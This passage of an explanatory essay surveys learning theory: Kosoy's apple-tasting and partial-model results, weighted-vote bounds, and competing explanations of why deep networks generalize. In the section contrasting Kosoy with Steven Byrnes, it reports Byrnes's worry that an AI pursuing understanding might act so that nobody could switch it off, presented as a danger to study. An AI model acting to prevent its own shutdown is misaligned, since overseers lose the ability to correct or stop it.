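With one rotten apple, the learner tastes every apple until it finds the rotten one, which is its only mistake. All finite classes belong to this first case too. At the other extreme, suppose the permitted labels can be any nonempty subset of {0, 1} at each instance. The adversary uses a new instance in each round. If the learner predicts only one label, the adversary reveals the other. If it predicts both, the adversary reveals 0, and 1 turns out to have been forbidden.

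The case of one good apple has no counterpart in Littlestone's theory. The adversary can offer the same apple repeatedly, and does so until the learner tastes it. The adversary then shows "rotten" and moves on to the next apple. If the learner discards the same apple 100 times, the adversary stops, and that apple turns out to be the good one, so all 100 discards were mistakes. Otherwise, the learner tastes 100 rotten apples. In both cases it makes at least 100 mistakes within 100 × 100 = 10,000 rounds.

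A learner can come close to this limit. It discards each apple the first 100 times it appears and then tastes it, unless it already knows that the apple is rotten. It discards the good apple at most 100 times. Each rotten apple it tastes must have appeared more than 100 times, so it tastes at most 100 of them in 10,000 rounds. In total, it makes at most 200 mistakes.

Kosoy had to deal with very deep trees to show that growth rates such as log *N* or the cube root of *N* can't occur. A marked branch may count towards some endpoints and not others, so a tree of high rank may need far more rounds than its rank. She proved that any tree of rank at least *m*² can be pruned to one of rank at least *m* with at most *m*² levels. The adversary can therefore always force about √*N* mistakes if the ambiguous dimension is infinite.

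The matching upper bound comes from a weighted vote. For an apple-tasting class with 2^300 hypotheses and a million rounds, every hypothesis starts with a weight of 1, which rises by 1% with each mistake the learner would have made if that hypothesis were true. The learner includes "rotten" in its prediction only if hypotheses with at least 99% of the weight permit it. If it leaves the label out and the apple is rotten, hypotheses with at least about 1% of the weight are refuted, and losing that weight offsets nearly all of the 1% rise for the others. If it includes the label, at most about 1% of the weight can rise. So the total grows by no more than about 0.01% per round. The true hypothesis's weight can't exceed the total, so the learner makes at most about 31,000 mistakes, or 3% of the rounds.

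For infinite classes with a finite Littlestone dimension *d*, Kosoy first constructs a finite class to replace the original. Littlestone's algorithm would make at most *d* mistakes if it received the whole permitted set after each round. Kosoy therefore lists every way of running the algorithm on its own predictions with at most *d* corrections, and one entry in the list will match the true hypothesis on the instances that come up. For one good apple and 10,000 rounds, the list has 20,001 entries, and the learner runs the weighted vote on those.

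Some gaps remain between the upper and lower bounds, including a factor of √(log *N*). Randomized learners have the same three growth rates.

### Noise, actions and computing time

All of this assumes that the true hypothesis is in the class and that the data never contradict it. A single wrong reading from a soil sensor could permanently rule out the true hypothesis. Allowing for noise is an open problem, and Kosoy reports that her first attempts suggest the classical methods don't carry over. Her hypotheses also don't assign probabilities, so they can't distinguish a rare outcome from a common one if both are permitted.

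The learner doesn't act either, so it can't run an experiment to find out whether a label it has never seen is possible. Some control over the questions can make other growth rates possible besides the three above. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) found that when learners choose the order in which they judge *n* apples, the number of mistakes for some classes keeps growing, but no faster than log *n*.

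For Kosoy's larger question, the theory's most important omission is computing time. The weighted vote keeps a weight for every hypothesis, and no computer can store 2^300 weights. The optimal algorithm compares all possible sets of labels and would have to compute a dimension for each possible next step. The theorems also apply to any class, whether or not its hypotheses consist of parts. The theory defines what it means to learn a partial model, but it doesn't show how a learner could combine several into a larger one.

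When she announced the paper, Kosoy said that in unpublished results the ambiguous dimension "behaves nicely" under some ways of decomposing a class, but that her attempts to derive efficient compositional algorithms "haven't produced much so far". She still considered the framework potentially useful, but was more optimistic about other approaches, including an easier game in which the learner predicts only one label.

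### Predicting a single label

The idea for the easier game came from the work on robust decision making. Appel and Kosoy's agent uses an estimator that predicts the outcome of each action with a single probability distribution, even though the true model is a set of distributions. The estimator's error is the distance from its prediction to the nearest member of that set. If the true model specifies only that pumping works with a probability of at least 0.7, an estimate of 0.8 has no error, and the estimator never has to learn the set's boundary.

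The algorithm sets its predictions like the odds in a betting market. Each model has a bettor, and the bettor for a true model would reliably profit if the odds strayed far from that model's set. The algorithm chooses odds that keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor's profits can grow without limit. For 2^300 models, the squared errors add up to at most about 213 with 99% confidence, however many rounds there are.

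Reward still matters when acting on these estimates. If an action guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 and always gives 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 is consistent with the guarantee but too optimistic. Another bettor therefore profits whenever the market overestimates the reward. Appel and Kosoy used this method for MDPs with sets of transition probabilities and a fixed episode length. They reduced the growth of regret from the two-thirds power of the number of episodes to the square root, though their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

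In the deterministic version, the learner names one label and is right if the true hypothesis permits it, even if a different label appears. The gardener can say "moist" every day and never be wrong. For larger classes, the learner can use a weighted vote. Every hypothesis starts with a weight of 1, and the learner names the label with the most support, measured by the total weight of the hypotheses that permit it. After seeing the actual label, the learner discards every hypothesis that forbids it and doubles the weight of each remaining hypothesis that forbids the named label. Because the named label had the most support, the discarded weight is at least as large as the weight added by doubling, so the total never exceeds the original number of hypotheses. The true hypothesis has a weight of 2^*m* after *m* mistakes, so with 2^300 hypotheses the learner makes at most 300 mistakes. This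 bound is as good as the one for ordinary prediction, but the learner still has to keep a weight for every hypothesis.

Other researchers have studied the same problem because a question for a language model can have many acceptable answers, while the training data contain only one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method that needs a number of examples proportional only to the logarithm of the size of the class. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, found the optimal number of mistakes for infinite classes too, using another kind of tree. But they also showed that if no hypothesis is exactly right, the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best hypothesis can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even with only three hypotheses.

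*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with three labels to show that one-sided feedback can also make a class impossible to learn from random examples. All but one of the hypotheses in the class permit label 1 on every instance, plus either 2 or 3 depending on the instance. The remaining hypothesis permits 2 and 3 on every instance and never permits 1. A learner that saw the whole permitted set for one instance would know whether 1 is always right or always wrong. But if the examples show only 2s and 3s, the learner can't tell these cases apart, however many examples it sees.

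## Why deep learning generalizes, and what a theory of it would need

The weighted votes in Kosoy's theory of partial models make few mistakes, but no computer could run them on 2^300 hypotheses. Deep learning algorithms do run on real computers. They train neural networks, which are functions with up to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The usual training method, gradient descent, makes many small changes to the weights to reduce the network's errors on its training examples. The trained network often predicts well on new examples too, but nobody has a theorem that explains why.

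In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy calls it plausible that deep learning algorithms, such as those that train transformers (the networks behind today's language models), are "already learning algorithms for the frugal universal prior". This prior, which she is looking for, would favour simple hypotheses, cover realistic worlds and permit efficient planning and learning. If she is right, researchers could find it by studying networks instead of designing a compositional language. They could also find the strong guarantees that she thinks networks already satisfy but nobody can yet formulate. Kosoy sees a hint of such guarantees in people, who evolved for tasks such as gathering berries and running away from lions but can also write code and design rockets.

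Linear regression shows what a complete theory looks like. The hypothesis class consists of all linear functions of *d* inputs. After *n* examples, the expected squared error exceeds that of the best linear function by about *σ*²*d*/*n*, where *σ*² is the variance of the noise. Computing the solution takes about *nd*² steps. A comparable theory of transformers would need a class or prior, the rate at which errors or regret shrink, and a proof that gradient descent achieves this rate in feasible time.

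### Networks that can memorize random labels

Classical learning theory bounds the gap between a learner's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. The bound depends on the size or flexibility of the hypothesis class. If a class is too small to fit arbitrary labels, a good fit is evidence that the learner has found a real pattern.

Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that this reasoning doesn't work for neural networks. As *The paper that killed deep learning theory* recounts, they replaced the labels in CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with random ones and then trained standard networks on it. The networks still learned the training labels almost perfectly, and training took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the true labels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a network learned random labels with 95.2% accuracy.

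A network that has memorized random CIFAR10 labels can only guess on new images, so it gets about 90% of them wrong. The gap between its training error and its test error is about 90 percentage points. Any valid bound on this gap that depends only on the hypothesis class and the training method must be at least that large. Training on the true labels changes neither the class nor the method, so the bound is still at least about 90 points, although the actual gap is far smaller.

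The usual precautions against memorization, such as weight decay, which pushes the weights towards zero during training, don't explain the difference either. Networks generalized on the true labels without these precautions, and could still memorize most of the random labels on ImageNet with them. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels on *n* examples with *d* inputs. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so 103,072 weights are enough to fit any labels on them, and practical networks have millions.

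Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that older frameworks can account for this behaviour if a soft preference for simple solutions replaces the hard limit on the class. One such framework assigns a prior probability *P*(*h*) to each hypothesis *h* before training. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, all hypotheses then satisfy

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*).

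Suppose a hypothesis of *L* bits has a prior probability of 2^-*L*, as in the Solomonoff prior. If training on the true labels produced a network that could be compressed to 5,000 bits, then with 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, its test error would exceed its training error by at most 19 percentage points. Random labels have no pattern, so a network that has memorized them needs about 166,000 bits, and the bound rises to 107 points. Since error can't exceed 100%, the bound guarantees nothing for the random labels, as it should, but it is useful for the true ones, even though the hypothesis class is the same.

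The 5,000 bits are hypothetical, and real networks don't compress that well. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds of this general type by compressing trained networks. Their bounds show that the networks do better than guessing, but even for handwritten digits, the best bounds were about ten times the error of leading networks. The formula also applies to whichever hypothesis training produces, so it can't explain why gradient descent would produce a simple one.

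### A small circuit that is hard to learn

The idea that networks find short programs that fit the data can't fully explain why they generalize. A counterexample is noisy sparse parity, a version of the odd-or-even problem in which only a few positions matter. In one case, each input is a row of 1,000 random bits, and the label is the parity (odd or even) of the number of ones at ten secret positions. One label in ten is again wrong.

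A circuit of nine gates, each of which compares two bits, computes the correct answer. Specifying the ten positions takes about 78 bits, so a few hundred examples are again enough in principle. With 10,000 examples, the bound above would limit this circuit's gap between training and test error to about five points. But there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten positions out of 1,000. The best published methods are faster than trying them all, but their running time grows exponentially with the number of secret positions.

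Gradient descent has trouble here because it relies on small improvements. A network that has found nine of the ten positions predicts no better than one that has found none, since the missing bit is equally likely to be zero or one. In the password game, a partly correct password likewise gave no hint.

Yet networks have learned to predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, a problem that scientists had worked on for decades without finding a simple rule. A theory of deep learning needs a notion of simplicity under which predicting protein shapes is easy and learning noisy sparse parity is hard. The length of the shortest program probably doesn't meet this requirement. Evolution had to produce proteins that fold reliably, which may be part of the explanation, since it could make their shapes easier to predict than they seem.

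*Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) discusses a learnable case, staircase functions, which suggests what such a notion might include. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, multiplying bits gives their parity. A staircase function adds up the first secret bit, the product of the first two, the product of the first three, and so on. The last term is as complex as the parity of all ten. But the first bit alone already helps to predict the total, and once the network has found it, the second bit helps too. Gradient descent can learn such functions in polynomial time on specially designed networks. Learnability therefore depends on whether useful intermediate steps lead to the solution, as well as on how long the solution is.

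### Starting from guarantees or from algorithms

Kosoy asks which guarantees would make an AI system safe and then looks for algorithms that satisfy them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues for starting from the algorithms instead. He would take designs that could plausibly reach human-level intelligence, such as deep networks or brain-like learners, and study how they might go wrong. Byrnes grants that the two approaches could converge, since anyone who proves a useful property of an algorithm can add it to the list of desired guarantees. His larger worry is that Kosoy's approach leads to theorems about the wrong algorithms.

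The theorems Byrnes has in mind describe learners that update probabilities on a list of hypotheses, none of which pursues a goal of its own. He doubts that such a learner could invent new concepts as well as people do. He thinks this requires a system that chooses which thoughts to pursue and receives rewards for the good ones. For example, to predict where an alignment researcher's next idea will lead, an AI would need to have come up with the idea itself. But a system that pursues understanding as a goal might work out that it would understand more if nobody could switch it off. If a regret bound for such a system exists, Byrnes expects that its proof would need to deal with this danger explicitly.

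Byrnes described Bayesian agents as a benchmark for measuring other algorithms. Kosoy replied in the comments that her claim is stronger. In her view, the Bayesian regret (average regret over a prior) of any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must vanish in the limit for some natural prior. She thinks this is true of deep reinforcement learning too, but that researchers don't yet know how to describe the right prior and the rate of convergence.

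This claim depends heavily on which priors count as "natural". A gambler who always plays the left of two slot machines has no regret under a prior that assigns probability 1 to the left one paying more. Almost any behaviour looks good under some prior, so the claim has little content until someone specifies which priors qualify. An agent whose regret vanishes in the limit can also still take bad actions early on, and people might be unable to reverse the action in Byrnes's example.

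As a lead, Kosoy pointed to work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues on three-layer networks. They proved that gradient descent on a sufficiently large network can learn any function that a smaller network of similar shape can express, provided that the smaller network's units respond smoothly to their inputs. The number of examples and the computing time required are both polynomial. The theorem has all the parts of a complete theory, but it applies only to networks that have far fewer layers than a transformer and learn from a fixed set of examples. It doesn't cover agents that act.

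### What current theories assume and prove

Researchers outside Kosoy's programme have proposed other explanations of deep learning, several of which also rely on compositional structure. Danhofer and colleagues call a function compositionally sparse if it combines a polynomial number of simpler functions, each depending on only a few variables. To approximate a smooth function of ten variables to within 0.1, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of 10^10 weights. If the function is compositionally sparse, a deep network whose connections match the function's structure needs only about 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

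They also prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse, because a circuit of small gates can compute it. Deep networks of reasonable size can therefore express all such functions. But compositional sparsity alone can't explain which functions networks learn, because the parity circuit and pseudorandom functions have it too. On standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every circuit of polynomial size from examples, as Danhofer and colleagues point out. Kosoy's conjecture that some forms of compositionality make learning efficient could still be true, but the right form must be much narrower than compositional sparsity.

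Extra information about the parts can make learning feasible again. If a learner has training examples for each of the simpler functions, it can learn them separately and combine them. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that language models benefit in this way when they write out intermediate steps before answering.

*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) proves a related result for gradient descent. Each example has many labels, which form a hierarchy that the algorithm doesn't know. A photograph might have labels for curves and dark areas, then for wheels and windows, and finally for "car". Each label at the first level is the sign of a low-degree polynomial in the input, and each label at a later level is the sign of a low-degree polynomial in the labels one level before.

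The algorithm trains one layer at a time, while all deeper layers pass on their input unchanged. Each layer starts with random features of the current output, and training only adjusts the weights that combine them. This is a convex problem, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a bad local solution. The first layer learns the labels at the first level, but its outputs may be weak, such as 0.5 where the correct answer is 1. Further layers strengthen them before the network learns the next level. The proof shows that this is always possible by using the function 1.5*x* − 0.5*x*³, which takes 0.5 to 0.69, then to 0.87 and then to 0.98.

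If the degree of the polynomials is fixed, both the number of examples and the computing time are polynomial. The hierarchy can also be very deep. For any circuit of polynomial size, Daniely can construct a hierarchy that includes the circuit's output as one of its labels. Earlier results of this kind covered only circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of their size.

The parity of ten secret bits shows how much the extra labels help. Suppose every example came with correct labels for each of the 1,000 bits, the parity of the first two secret bits, the parity of the first three, and so on up to all ten. Each label would depend on at most two simpler ones, so Daniely's theorem would apply, which it wouldn't with only the final label. Even with all the labels, the theorem's error bound contains the fifth power of the number of labels, about 10^15 here, so it guarantees nothing until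 there are at least that many examples. Daniely expects that better bounds are possible.

Daniely argues that people supply such intermediate labels unintentionally, because the internet contains descriptions of everything from simple shapes to complex ideas. In his supporting model, a teacher's brain is a circuit, and each extra label is a majority vote among randomly chosen parts of it. With enough of these labels, a learnable hierarchy almost certainly exists. Whether real data have this structure is an empirical question. In practice, an example usually comes with only one of its labels, and engineers train all layers together. Daniely notes that other algorithms can learn these hierarchies from a single label per example, but nobody has proved this for gradient descent on neural networks.

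Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory mainly concerns how much data learning requires. It relies on the fact that many settings of a network's weights can produce the same function. Take a model with two weights, *a* and *b*, that predicts *abx* from an input *x*. If the outcome doesn't depend on *x*, the model is right whenever either weight is zero, so the correct settings form two crossing lines instead of a single point. For a Bayesian learner, which averages over all settings according to their probability, the expected excess error after *n* examples is about *λ*/*n*. *λ*, called the learning coefficient, is usually half the number of weights, which would be 1 here, but the crossing lines reduce it to 1/2, as if the model had a single weight.

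This explains the soft preference for simplicity more precisely. A large network can need little data if many settings of its weights implement a good solution. Unlike a classical bound, the theory predicts the actual error as the amount of data grows. But the prediction is for an ideal Bayesian learner, which averages over all settings of the weights, and that is infeasible for a large network. Gradient descent follows one path through the possible settings, and the theory doesn't yet explain why that path should lead to the solutions the Bayesian learner favors.

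A less formal hypothesis is that deep learning is a kind of program synthesis, a search for simple programs that explain the data. The best evidence for this comes from working out what trained networks compute. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorized these and failed on the rest, but much later in training it began to answer the other pairs correctly. By then it was representing numbers as angles and adding them with trigonometric identities, like moving a hand around a clock with 113 hours.

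The hypothesis fits the experiments with random labels, since random labels have no short program for a network to find. But it doesn't explain how gradient descent finds short programs when they exist, or why it fails on noisy sparse parity. One suggestion is that learnable programs can be reached through simpler ones, as staircase functions can. To make this precise, researchers would need to define when two settings of continuous weights implement the same program. In the addition example, weight decay is known to favour the general method over memorization, but it is unclear how far this explanation extends to larger networks.

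| Approach | What networks can express | Data needed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional sparsity | All efficiently computable functions | Good rates under further assumptions | Infeasible in the worst case |
| Deep hierarchical models | Any circuit of polynomial size, as one of many labels | Polynomial, with all labels | Polynomial, with layerwise training |
| Singular learning theory | Not its main subject | Predicts the error of an ideal Bayesian learner | No guarantee for gradient descent |
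| Program synthesis | Algorithms identified in some trained networks | No theorem | No theorem |

Daniely's theorem comes closest to what Kosoy's conjecture requires, since it covers both the data and the computing time needed to learn a rich class. But its guarantees apply only to new examples from the same source as the training data. A frugal universal prior would also have to support planning, and the argument from alignment requires guarantees that hold in situations the training data did not contain.

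### Why Kosoy doesn't prioritize this research

Kosoy regards deep learning theory as a relevant route to the frugal universal prior, but in 2023 she gave two reasons for not prioritizing it. The first is that academics already give it a lot of attention, and she considers singular learning theory one of their interesting approaches. This attention is a good reason to expect progress on generalization, but less so on agents, which most of the results above don't address.

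Her second reason is that a breakthrough could substantially advance AI capabilities. Daniely's suggestions for future work show how this might happen, since they include practical learning algorithms based more directly on hierarchies. Kosoy acknowledges that the same concern may apply to other parts of her agenda. For example, a frugal prior with an efficient learning algorithm could help people build more capable agents.

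Kosoy also sees benefits for alignment, because even a theory that can't produce numerical predictions by itself can make it safer to extrapolate from experiments. She therefore thinks alignment researchers can reasonably work on deep learning theory if they are especially well placed to do so and have the judgement to withhold results when necessary.
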